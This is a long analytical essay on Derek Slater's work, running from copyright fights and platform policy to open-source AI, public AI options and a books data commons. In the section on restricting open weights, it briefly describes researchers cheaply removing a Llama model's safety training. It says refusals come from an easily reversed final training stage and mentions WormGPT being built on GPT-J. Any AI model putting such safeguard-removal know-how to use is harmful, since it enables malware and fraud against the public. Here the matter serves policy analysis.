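# Derek Slater on open-source AI, public AI and governing openness

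## Slater's career and views on copyright and platform rules before 2023

Derek Slater is a technology policy strategist who writes on copyright, access to information and, since 2023, open-source AI. He has been a student activist, a campaigner at a civil liberties group, a policy director at Google and a consultant. He has published little, and much of his AI work has co-authors. His work matters mainly because he took arguments that open-internet advocates had developed in the copyright fights of the 2000s against film studios and record labels, and applied them to the question of who gets to build AI.

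Slater's work on AI uses several technical terms. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Pretraining is the expensive first stage of training, on a very large dataset, and fine-tuning is cheaper further training for a particular use, such as answering legal questions. Training produces the model's parameters, or weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Open-source AI is AI whose components people are free to use, study, change and share, but there is no agreement on how many components a developer must release for the term to apply. Someone who has only the weights can run and fine-tune a model but cannot inspect its training data.

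Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, not the underlying facts or ideas. Even where it applies, it has limits. For example, the buyer of a book may resell it, and a critic may quote from it. Fair use, the broadest of these limits in US law, allows some copying without permission. Courts decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Slater first encountered fair use when he was accused of copyright infringement.

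### The Diebold memos

In the autumn of 2003 Slater, then a Harvard undergraduate, posted thousands of internal documents from Diebold Election Systems on his university web page. Diebold had some 33,000 voting machines in use across the United States, and the documents, which a hacker had taken that March, discussed flaws in the machines' software and security. The company invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which internet providers, including universities, risk liability if they ignore a complaint of infringement. Harvard disabled the page, and Slater faced a violation on his student record, according to *Student Accused of Violating Copyrights* (Zhou, 2003). Two violations meant losing network access for a year.

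John Palfrey, who ran Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, told Zhou how the four fair use factors applied. He said Slater's purpose was academic rather than commercial, the documents were factual, and Diebold had never meant to sell them, so there was no market to damage. Slater was an affiliate of the centre, so this was a friendly reading. The university's lawyers acknowledged only that Slater believed the posting was fair use, according to the Berkman Center's *Palfrey on DMCA and Diebold; Crimson Reports Slater's Story*. They decided not to count it against him, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Will Not Be Disciplined for Memos* (2003), but did not find that it was lawful. Diebold could still have sued Slater, but two Swarthmore College students had meanwhile sued Diebold for abusing copyright law, and the company gave up trying to stop the memos from spreading,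 according to Mother Jones' *The Paperless Chase*.

Slater then joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group for internet users, as its activism coordinator. In a June 2006 post, while Congress was holding hearings on closing the "analog hole," he objected that the hole was often the last refuge for fair use (EFF, 2006). The analog hole lets people re-record a film or song from an ordinary analog output even when digital locks stop them from copying the file. Digital locks do not apply the four-factor test for fair use, so they block lawful copying as well as unlawful copying.

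### Google, and the interests to know about

Slater helped build Google's public policy team from 2007 to 2022 and was the company's Global Director of Information Policy for the last three of those years, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Derek Slater*. According to the fuller biography printed with his *The evolving shape of “The Copyright Wars”*, he organised start-ups, venture capitalists and civil society groups against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill against foreign piracy sites. The bill failed in 2012. He also mobilised support for broadband legislation in Nashville and San Francisco as head of policy strategy and campaigns for Google Fiber, the company's broadband business. Both accounts are Slater's own, and neither shows how much he contributed to the results.

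After Google, Slater co-founded the consultancy Proteus Strategies with Betsy Masiello, who had led Google's policy work on privacy and economic impact and then held senior policy jobs at Uber and the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Betsy Masiello*. Slater has also done consulting work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The firm disclosed this when it published a podcast conversation with him, a16z's *AI's Data Access Question*, and added that the views were his own and the conversation was not part of a paid engagement. The host, Matt Perault, recalled that their exchanges on the subject had begun with how a firm like his should approach copyright and AI.

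Slater has worked for one of the largest beneficiaries of copyright's limits and for an investor with a stake in them. These ties are relevant, but they don't determine whether his arguments are sound. He was already making some of these arguments during the Diebold affair, before either paid him.

### Testimony on platform rules

Slater appeared before legislators for Google several times. The House of Commons of Canada's *ETHI Committee Report* lists him as a witness in Ottawa in May 2019, and he later appeared in Washington and before a British committee. Because he spoke for the company each time, his testimony is evidence of Google's position and only indirectly of his own.

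Its main subject was how YouTube finds and removes videos that break its rules. Software compares each upload with videos that YouTube has already banned, and a human reviewer decides what to do if it finds a resemblance. After a removal, the system keeps a digital fingerprint to block further copies. In *Written Testimony of Derek Slater*, Slater (2019) told the House Committee on Homeland Security that staff reviewed more than a million suspected terrorist videos in the first quarter of 2019 and found that only about 90,000 broke the terrorism policy, which shows why human review matters. A second *Written Testimony of Derek Slater* (2019), to the Senate Commerce Committee, reported that automated systems were the first to flag over 87% of the 9 million videos YouTube removed in the second quarter. At a June 2020 hearing, whose transcript UK Parliament published, Slater explained that people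 stay involved because automated tools can find patterns across large amounts of data but are worse at judging context. A clip that counts as incitement in one setting may be part of a legitimate news report in another.

After the terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users uploaded copies of the attacker's video to YouTube as fast as one per second. Slater told the House committee that YouTube had automatically rejected clips without waiting for anyone to check whether they were news.

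In the Andreessen Horowitz conversation, Slater draws lessons for AI from platform-era disputes over copyright and access, rather than from this testimony. Under YouTube's arrangement with rightsholders, they can have an infringing video taken down or leave it up and collect most of the advertising money. Slater expects similar deals for AI systems whose outputs include protected characters. He also discusses Facebook's legal victory over a service that let users combine several social media feeds in one place. Facebook treated the service's bot as a form of hacking. Slater grants that Facebook had genuine property and contract claims, but says that such rulings are also how walled gardens come about. He also draws on early suits against search engines and on robots.txt, the file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers may visit. Both bear on AI training data.

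### "The copyright wars are almost over"

Slater's main statement from just before his AI work is a short essay, "The evolving shape of 'The Copyright Wars'". It is undated, but it discusses the European Media Freedom Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. Its publisher described the essay's series as recently published in a note of 19 January 2023 introducing Zygmuntowski's *Gatekeepers of open* (2023), so the essay dates from late 2022 or the first days of 2023.

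Slater was answering "The Paradox of Open", a 2021 essay by Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank. It is about the open movement, the loose alliance behind Wikipedia, free software and open-access publishing. Keller and Tarkowski argued that the movement had developed while fighting publishers and entertainment companies that restricted access to information, and had treated the new internet platforms as allies. They wrote that once a few platforms dominated the web, freely available material mostly added to the power of whoever had the best means to exploit it, and open licences did nothing to prevent this. In their view, the copyright wars were "almost over", and conflicts about privacy, AI and dominant platforms had replaced them.

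Slater accepted most of this. He agreed that the movement's old focus was too narrow and that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" was a poor guide to policy. But he rejected the claim that the older conflict had ended. Large rightsholders were still suing organizations such as the nonprofit Internet Archive. EU countries were still writing the Copyright Directive of 2019 into national law, and Slater expected more litigation over its scope. Above all, media companies had found ways outside copyright law to get what they wanted from copyright.

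Other respondents disputed Keller and Tarkowski's premises. Boyle (2023), in *Straw Men and Weak Reeds*, said that they had invented a naive open movement that overlooked private power, in order to correct it. By contrast, Open Future's *Beyond the fetish of open* suggested giving up on openness as a goal in itself. Slater's position was closer to Keller and Tarkowski's. They quoted him with approval in Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) and took him to mean that copyright advocacy should expand its focus rather than switch it.

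### Paying for links

Most of Slater's evidence concerns news. Ancillary copyright is an extra right that lets news publishers charge for links or short extracts that ordinary copyright would leave free. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 has a similar result but works differently. The government can designate a platform, which must then negotiate payment with news businesses. If the talks fail, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. A designated platform must also give publishers notice of algorithm changes that could affect links to their work.

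When Slater wrote, the Australian government had not designated any company under its code, but the threat had been enough to make Google and Facebook strike deals. He called this using the code as a cudgel. Canada's draft law was more explicit, providing that the limitations and exceptions in the Copyright Act did not restrict the bargaining. Slater saw this as an admission that making someone pay for linking and quoting takes away some of the public's freedom to do both. He added that such schemes had worked badly even by their own goals. Australian money went quickly to News Corp and other prominent publishers, while smaller ones had mixed results at best, and ancillary copyright elsewhere had done particular harm to small publishers. The essay gives no figures for these findings.

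Supporters of the laws base their case on bargaining power, not copyright. They argue that reporting is expensive, that Google and Facebook collect much of the advertising money that used to pay for it, and that no single newspaper can risk disappearing from either. A publisher therefore cannot hold out for a fair price, even if news as a whole makes the platforms more valuable. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, raised a version of this argument at the June 2020 hearing. He asked YouTube's Leslie Miller what would be a fair split between the organisation that employs the journalists and checks the facts and the platform that distributes the result. Miller would not name a figure.

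If that account is right, it matters little that copyright lets anyone link without paying, because a competition remedy can require payments that no property right would support. Slater instead attributed the industry's troubles to far greater competition for readers and advertisers, which a charge on links does not change. The two sides disagree about why newspapers lost their income, and in the essay Slater asserts his explanation more than he argues for it.

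Canada passed its law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. That August, Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay. In November, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. In Australia, Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals, and that December the government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers. Publishers did receive substantial payments, which supports the case for the laws. But the payments lasted only as long as a platform wanted news on its service, and Meta had little interest in keeping it.

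### Special treatment for publishers, and for platforms

Slater saw the same pattern in laws on online safety and media freedom. Publishers had tried and failed to get an exemption from content removal in the EU's Digital Services Act. The UK's Online Safety Bill, as it then stood, gave platforms special duties towards news publishers and let regulators second-guess how platforms removed or ranked those publishers' content. The proposed Media Freedom Act would give established broadcasters and publishers the right to be carried and displayed prominently. Slater thought such privileges would go to publishers with the staff to deal with a regulator. He was also troubled that British politicians had presented the UK privileges as protection from "woke" technology companies, which to him meant government choosing between viewpoints.

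Slater's forecast that the trend favoured publishers has proved fairly accurate. The UK bill became law in 2023 with protections for news publishers, and the EU adopted its act in 2024 with a procedure that large platforms must follow before they remove a recognised outlet's content. This is less clearly a bad thing than Slater made it seem. In his own account of Christchurch, clips were rejected before anyone asked whether they were news, which is a decent argument for giving news organisations some right to be heard.

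The essay reads least like a defence of Slater's former employer when it predicts how platforms would respond to such laws. Slater wrote that they would prefer to block the laws, but that their "second best option" was to win favour with governments by cutting special deals with certain publishers. He thought this would be bad for media independence and competition. Over time, he also expected the affected platforms to lobby for regulation in the name of a level playing field, so that start-ups would carry the same burdens. Meta's withdrawal fits neither prediction. Google's Canadian settlement partly fits the first, but the money goes to a collective that distributes it among eligible outlets rather than to a few favoured ones.

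Slater thought advocates needed to do more than oppose bad laws. In the earlier copyright fights, he wrote, they could tell the entertainment industry that its business would adapt, and it did. He was less confident about journalism. Its value to a democracy exceeds what individual readers will pay, so the market alone will produce too little of it, and doing nothing would cause harm. He pointed to more public funding for civic media and to the writer Cory Doctorow's proposal to restructure the advertising market, including the practices of Google and Facebook.

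He gave most space to Keller and Tarkowski's own remedy of "digital public spaces", online services that answer to their users and communities instead of to the market or the state alone. Wikipedia and the Firefox browser were existing examples, borrowed from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, and a Dutch coalition of broadcasters and cultural institutions called PublicSpaces was trying to build more. "Just as we shouldn't expect a bookstore to do a library's job", Slater wrote, society could not expect commercial platforms and publishers to meet all its needs for information, however well governments regulated them. Slater did not say in the essay who would pay for such services or how they would win users from the platforms. The same questions apply to the public options for AI that he began to propose in 2023.

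## Open-source AI and the power of large companies: the 2023 argument and what followed

Slater's proposals for public options in AI came out of a larger argument about whether open-source AI would weaken the biggest technology companies. He made that argument with Betsy Masiello, his partner at Proteus Strategies, in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, an essay dated 16 June 2023. They answered the title's question with "It Depends," and nothing in the text separates his views from hers.

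Slater and Masiello expected open models to put pressure on large companies, but not necessarily to displace them. They were arguing against two groups they thought were too sure of themselves. One group concluded from the cost of training a foundation model that a few large companies would inevitably control AI, and treated open source as unimportant. The other expected open source to end those companies' control. A typical prediction, in Schneier on Security's *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter*, was that open models would "wrest power from the large tech corporations".

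### Firefox, Android and the business around a free product

Plenty of open-source AI already existed in mid-2023. Meta had released LLaMA, a language model that hobbyists soon ran on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a small, very cheap computer. A research council in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon 40B, which performed about as well as many closed models. Slater and Masiello thought such releases might already be turning language models into a commodity, which would leave no developer with a lasting advantage from owning one.

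The history of software made them cautious. Firefox, Mozilla's open-source browser, pushed its competitors to improve and gave people another choice, yet most people still use one of a few other browsers. Android, also open source, did far better and runs on a large share of the world's phones, but Google controls much of its development, and governments have pursued Google for abusing its position in mobile software. So a good open product may not attract many users, and if it does, its sponsor may still control it. ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, has carried a similar warning about AI, urging competition authorities to treat open infrastructure as a possible source of market power.

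A company can profit from a product it gives away by selling something that people need alongside it. Slater and Masiello expected businesses to grow up around open models, for example by tuning them for particular jobs or running them for customers, and warned that those markets might also become concentrated. They borrowed a range of possible outcomes from the investor Elad Gil, from a single winner to a collection of niches, and did not choose among them. That makes the essay hard to refute, but it makes the useful claim that free models may shift market power to these related markets instead of removing it.

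The power of large companies is clearest in computing. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes a hardware layer concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia and Google dominate chip design, and developers who use Nvidia's chips depend on its proprietary software, which makes switching difficult. Electricity is also scarce, and the wait for a new grid connection is five to seven years in some regions. Although anyone can download the weights of a large open model, most people who want to run it at scale must rent someone else's machines.

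### What a downloaded model leaves fixed

Slater and Masiello also argued that the analogy with open-source software breaks down technically. A programmer who dislikes how an open-source program works can rewrite the relevant code, but a model's weights contain no equivalent line to edit. The weights reflect the developer's choices about training data and model design. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but doesn't redo those choices. If the developer included very little Swahili, for example, someone who wants a good Swahili model starts from a poor base. Everyone who built on LLaMA therefore inherited Meta's choices about data and design.

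The essay's phrase "locked in" is a little strong, because a well-funded developer can continue pretraining a downloaded model on large amounts of new text. Rewriting a big piece of open-source software is also expensive, as Slater and Masiello acknowledged. Still, models and software do differ here, and licences can add to the difference. The essay calls LLaMA open source, although Meta had licensed that first version only for non-commercial research. Later versions allow commercial use, but Nobel and colleagues point out that a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate licence from Meta, and that Meta prohibits certain uses for everyone.

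In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mitchell Baker (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about European governments that might adopt Chinese open models. She co-founded the Mozilla project and led it for more than 25 years, so she knows Firefox's position well. She writes that a government hosting such a model on its own servers still doesn't know how the developer made it and can't in practice steer or replace it. The government has the legal right to make its own version, but little of the experience needed to do so. She recommends that anyone adopting such a model have an exit plan.

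### BLOOM, GPT-4 and two different costs

If inherited choices are the problem, the remedy is for more organisations to do their own pretraining. To show that this was possible, Slater and Masiello relied mainly on BLOOM, a model that writes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Over 1,000 researchers worked on it for a year. They trained it for 117 days on a French public supercomputer, with a computing grant worth about €3 million. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train, over 30 times the value of that grant at mid-2023 exchange rates.

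The comparison is too favorable to BLOOM, however, because the €3 million covers computing but not the researchers' time. If each of 1,000 people had given only two weeks, at €1,500 a week, their work would have been worth another €3 million. BLOOM was also far less capable than GPT-4. GPT-3 is a fairer comparison. It was almost the same size as BLOOM, reportedly cost over $4 million, and was released by OpenAI two years earlier. A public collaboration could therefore afford roughly what the leading company had spent two years before, while that company's costs were rising about 25-fold. Slater and Masiello conceded much of this, writing that BLOOM's makers had not designed it to compete with commercial products and that it was a long way from "the proverbial 'start-up in a garage'".

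Using a model is a separate expense. The essay cites an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run. At that rate, OpenAI would have spent the equivalent of GPT-4's training bill in under five months. The cost of a given quality of output has since collapsed. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. (A token is a word or part of one.)

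Being able to use someone else's model cheaply helps a start-up that builds on it, but does much less for one that wants to train a leading model itself. The essay noted signs that development costs were falling, and they were falling for developers who only wanted to match an older model. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, though that figure excluded earlier experiments and staff. Nobel and colleagues add that DeepSeek's models rival the proprietary Western systems "upon which they were built", so part of the saving may have depended on other companies' spending. Baker calls it a "genuinely open question" how organisations that exist for public benefit would finance the largest training runs.

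### Are smaller developers' models good enough?

Slater and Masiello thought the answer to the question in their title depended on whether, even if large companies always built the best models, a variety of other organisations could build ones good enough for the vast majority of uses. The best model wins in some markets, but in others customers choose on price, marketing or convenience once a model reaches a certain standard. A firm that sorts invoices, for example, does not need a model that can do original mathematics.

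Evidence since then on the quality of open models has been favourable. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. They also report a test on complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital, in which an open-weight Llama model suggested possible diagnoses about as well as leading proprietary AI. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, puts the performance gap at about 15%. These are averages, and a gap that is trivial for customer service may matter a great deal for difficult research. But a three-month lead is short for a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars to gain it.

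On 14 July 2026, the six most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, were all open models from Chinese companies, according to Baker. Over the preceding year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Neither number measures the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Hugging Face mostly hosts open models, so its downloads show who leads among open models but not how those models compare with closed ones.

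Some customers have reasons to prefer open weights even when a closed model is better. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds that closed models are often better for general analysis and drafting, but that open weights are necessary where confidential data must stay on site or a court needs an audit trail.

The evidence is less encouraging on whether a variety of organisations can build such models. The best-known open-weight models have come from Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek was a newcomer, and its success suggests that the American giants can be challenged. But it is a well-funded company, unlike BLOOM's thousand researchers or EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that Slater and Masiello also praised. Companies can also change their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg,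 who had promoted open models as Meta's strategy in 2024, wrote a year later that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind if they were not improved.

Open-weight models now constrain what closed developers can charge, and they have brought new rivals into the market. They have done much less to spread the ability to train a leading model. The Firefox and Android comparisons suggested roughly this outcome.

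### Degrees of openness, and rules to match

Slater and Masiello described "a gradient from closed to open" instead of two categories. This improved on the usual debate, but many actual systems can't be ranked on a single scale. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves. Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but would not describe the training data. Which company is more open depends on whether someone wants to run the model, study its origins or find out why it refused a request.

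For this reason, Nobel and colleagues divide AI into eight components, including computing, data, weights and the people who do the work, and assess each one separately. They conclude that opening weights "achieves little if compute remains controlled by a handful of firms". They also think closed models can support real competition if outsiders can freely build applications and plug-ins for them. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* makes a related case for opening up the way a model accesses a user's documents and other context, whoever owns the weights. Slater and Masiello's earlier point about pretraining was similar, since LLaMA's weights were available but the decisions behind them weren't open to change.

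Other critics doubt that openness does much to limit the power of large companies. Two months after the essay appeared, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found in *Open (for Business)* that companies and others often used "open" more as aspiration or marketing than as a technical description. Meredith Whittaker, president of the private messaging service Signal, develops the argument in *Open Source* (2026). She accepts that open models are useful, and Signal itself uses a small one to find and blur faces in photographs without sending the images anywhere. But she says that large models still require enormous amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and that open release does not weaken the big companies' distribution networks or their power to set standards. In her view, saying otherwise distracts people from finding solutions that would.

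Slater and Masiello named nearly the same barriers as Whittaker and proposed public datasets and computing to lower them, so the two sides disagree less in practice than it seems. They differ on how much pressure open models can exert in the meantime. The rise of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers suggests that Whittaker underestimates that pressure. She would presumably reply that power has moved from one centre to another, since she describes the United States and China as the two poles of AI. Even so, a small company in Nairobi or Lisbon is better off with a choice between American and Chinese developers than with only one country's.

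Rules can also keep small developers out. Slater and Masiello wanted AI regulation to be proportionate. They suggested that governments could exempt developers below some threshold, or help everyone comply, so that small and open-source projects would get "adequate oversight" without excessive paperwork. The EU's AI Act exempts developers who release a general-purpose model under a qualifying open licence from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Atkinson (2025) objects to such exemptions in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. He would hold open models to the same standards as proprietary ones, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

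His objection largely doesn't apply to help with compliance, which lowers the cost of meeting a standard without changing the standard itself. But such help is no use when an open developer cannot fulfill a duty at all. According to Nobel and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required monitoring and other work after release that is impossible once other people have copies of the weights.

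### The dispute over restricting open weights

Slater and Masiello's essay mentioned safety and liability early on as subjects of debate about open source, then set both aside to focus on competition. Since then, Slater has taken no known public position on whether developers should release the weights of the most powerful models. In the 2026 conversation with a16z, he discusses competition at length, but in terms of access to training data. His support for open-source AI does not imply that he opposes every restriction on it.

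The case for restriction starts from the control a closed developer keeps. It runs the model on its own servers, where it can block dangerous requests, close a customer's account and fix a flaw for everyone at once. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and it cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. This is consistent with the point that fine-tuning cannot undo pretraining. A model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while its refusals of harmful requests come from a short final stage of training that is much easier to reverse.

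Advocates of restriction conclude that a developer has to judge the danger correctly before release, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to release openly. Petropoulos and colleagues, who work at a European think tank, warn that governments are promoting open models while leaving significant risks largely unaddressed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, with tiers of release that depend on how well a developer has demonstrated a model's safety. In their 2023 essay, Slater and Masiello cited GPT-J, an EleutherAI model, as evidence that organisations outside the large companies could build their own models. Criminals later used GPT-J as the basis for WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails.

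Microsoft (2026) published the main reply, an open letter that also appears as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its premise is that being closed does not by itself make a model safe. Thieves can steal the weights, customers can misuse the models, and the models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The letter's supporters add that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so network defenders need similarly capable models that they can examine and run themselves.

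Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computing, so free models can increase demand for what both companies sell. Their position fits Slater and Masiello's remarks about complementary businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have interests too. Techdirt quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the two companies would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions, which might cement Anthropic and OpenAI's lead.

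The reply is convincing about concentration and defenders' needs, but it does not address the point about recall. A company can repair a closed model after discovering a problem, but it can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. People who distrust the companies or governments that control access value open weights partly because they can't be recalled. Baker recounts that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for several weeks on national security grounds. Nobody could have suspended access to a model that users already had on their own machines.

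Liability law currently does little to settle the matter. Nobel and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes weights "as is" may face less legal risk than one who keeps control, because it can say it had no control over later misuse. A developer that publishes its safety tests, meanwhile, gives future plaintiffs evidence. Making developers liable for what others do with their weights would correct that incentive, but small teams often can't survive lawsuits that large companies can. Such a rule could therefore reduce the competition that Slater and Masiello wanted to protect, and their essay offers no way to weigh safety against competition.

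The three-month lag makes the choice harder, because a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may soon be available in an open one without reliable safeguards. It also limits what one country can achieve alone, since many of the leading open models are Chinese. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a US ban on those models, arguing that it would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. A 2026 Just Security article instead recommends testing all highly capable models before and after release, under the same rules wherever they come from. For open weights, the testing before release matters most, because a regulator can warn people about a released model but has no practical way to withdraw it.

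## Public options for AI and a shared collection of books, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Slater and Masiello proposed public options to address the cost of pretraining. They saw "tremendous potential" in these publicly funded services, which would be offered alongside private ones. They wanted support for open datasets such as Common Crawl, a free archive of about 4.5 billion web pages, and for data the market may neglect, such as text in languages other than English. They also favoured a pool of public data, public supercomputers like the one that trained BLOOM, and a public foundation model for academics, small businesses and government agencies. Most of these ideas came from other people's proposals. Slater and Masiello gave them two paragraphs and did not estimate their cost.

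They cited two government programmes as steps in this direction, but neither has led to a public model. The UK had committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, but by November 2023 the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models. In January 2024 the US launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and data. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) classes the pilot as outsourced provision, in which a government contracts with private companies. It classes Sweden's GPT-SW3, a model for the Nordic languages, and ABCI, a Japanese public computing service, as direct public provision. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre added another example in September 2025 with Apertus, a fully open model.

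Supporters now call the wider aim public AI, meaning models, data or computing power provided for public access, under public accountability, as lasting public goods. The common objection is that governments lack the money, speed or skill to keep up with industry. Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, makes this case in *A critique of the call for public AI*. The paper responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt University report that proposed that the US government own and run its own AI systems, from cloud computing to models. He thinks the biggest hurdle is staff, because the people who can build such systems have better offers elsewhere and a larger salary budget would not be enough to keep them. He also says that policy papers often rest on ideas six months out of date, which is a long time in AI.

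Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS and the internet, and that public money can also go to nonprofits or to joint bodies like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Those past successes don't show that a government could match leading AI companies. But Lockwood himself praises the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation for running national supercomputers through contractors for decades, so his criticism hardly applies to public computing. It applies even less to public data, because a collection of books does not go out of date in six months and libraries already employ people who know how to look after one.

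### Why AI developers want books

Slater's most detailed work on a public option concerns a shared collection of books. In *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training*, Tarkowski, Keller, Slater and Masiello (2024) asked how libraries and others might make digitised books widely available to AI developers. The four worked with Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences. They held workshops with AI developers, librarians and copyright scholars in February 2024 and published the paper in April. It presents the four authors' views, not the participants', and does not distinguish Slater's views from his co-authors'.

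A books data commons would be a broadly accessible, managed collection of digitised books for AI training, so that each developer need not build its own. Small developers briefly had something similar in Books3, which contained the text of more than 170,000 books. It apparently came from a website that did not have the right to distribute all of them. When EleutherAI released the Pile, an open training dataset, in 2020, Books3 made up over three-quarters of its books. After the press drew attention to Books3 in 2023, it featured in lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg, and rightsholders sent websites notices to take the Pile down.

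Developers want books partly for their length. Before a language model trains on a book, software cuts the text into chunks, shuffles them and converts them into tokens. In the authors' example, a 900-page book of 400,000 words becomes about 50 chunks of 8,000 words each. Each chunk is far longer than a typical web page, so the model gets practice in connecting ideas over long stretches of text. Books have also usually been edited, and they cover centuries and languages that are scarce online.

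The authors report no experiment comparing models trained with and without books. They rely partly on research about how reading affects people, which is a poor guide to how books affect models. Developers' preferences are better evidence. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), most developers of language models consider large collections of books essential.

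Google has scanned about 40 million books, many of them from partner libraries, and may already use them to train its models. Tarkowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the first 25 million scans cost $400 million, or $16 each. At that price, a rival would need $640 million to match Google's collection. They were too pessimistic in thinking that even large companies would find this impractical. Court records later showed that Anthropic had bought millions of print books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on this, however, so its example is little help to a university laboratory or a small start-up.

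### Copyright, contracts and digital locks

Even old books can have an uncertain copyright status. In 2024, every book published before 1929 was in the public domain in the United States, and the cutoff moves forward a year each January. Books from 1929 to 1963 are also in the public domain if nobody renewed the copyright, but renewal records are hard to search. In most other countries, copyright lasts for 50 or 70 years after the author's death, so someone has to find out when the author died. A book can therefore be in the public domain in one country and protected in another. Project Gutenberg, a volunteer-run library of old books, once blocked all access from Germany because of a German copyright claim over 18 titles.

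Most books are still in copyright. The majority of those are out of print, their owners no longer manage the rights, and no official register lists them, so even a developer with a large budget cannot simply find the owners and pay for permission. A smaller number of books carry open licences, but these generally require users to credit the author, and it is unclear how a developer should do that for one book among millions in a training set.

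Buying e-books does not solve the problem either. Publishers sell them under contracts that often forbid text mining or AI use, and in the United States such terms are generally thought to override fair use. Most e-books from major publishers also have digital locks, and breaking one can be illegal even when the intended use is lawful. Slater had made much the same complaint about films and music in 2006, when he defended the analog hole. Paper is the analog hole for books, so anyone who wants to rely on copyright's exceptions has to scan a printed copy or retype it.

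### Two routes to a collection

Tarkowski and colleagues compared two ways to build a commons. One uses only public-domain and openly licensed books. Developers have permission to use these, and many already exist as free scans, so the legal risk and cost are low. But they are a small share of all books, and most are old. A model trained only on books published before 1929 would pick up outdated language and the period's ideas about race and gender. Persuading living authors to adopt open licences would add some newer books, but only a small part of the twentieth century's output.

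The paper's example was EleutherAI's plan for a second version of the Pile without the disputed material. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, only part of it books. Small models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of similar size. This suggests a developer can make a respectable small model without unlicensed text, but it doesn't show that old books can replace new ones.

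The other route is to rely on exceptions to copyright, such as fair use in the United States or the text and data mining exceptions in EU and Japanese law, which permit copying for computational analysis under set conditions. This makes far more books available. The paper's model was HathiTrust, a nonprofit that major US university libraries founded in 2008 to preserve the digital copies they received from Google's scanning. Its research centre lets scholars analyse over 18 million books in more than 400 languages, about 58% of them in copyright. This collection is skewed too, with about half the books in English and nearly two-thirds in the humanities.

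HathiTrust is lawful largely because it restricts what leaves its servers. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued it for infringement, and federal courts ruled in 2012 and 2014 that its uses were fair. The appeals court held that libraries could copy whole books to build a full-text search engine and to give access to people who cannot read print, and it noted the security around the files. Researchers can analyse the full collection, for example to trace when a phrase came into use, in a "data capsule", a virtual computer on HathiTrust's own servers. The system limits what they can export, so they cannot remove the text of a protected book.

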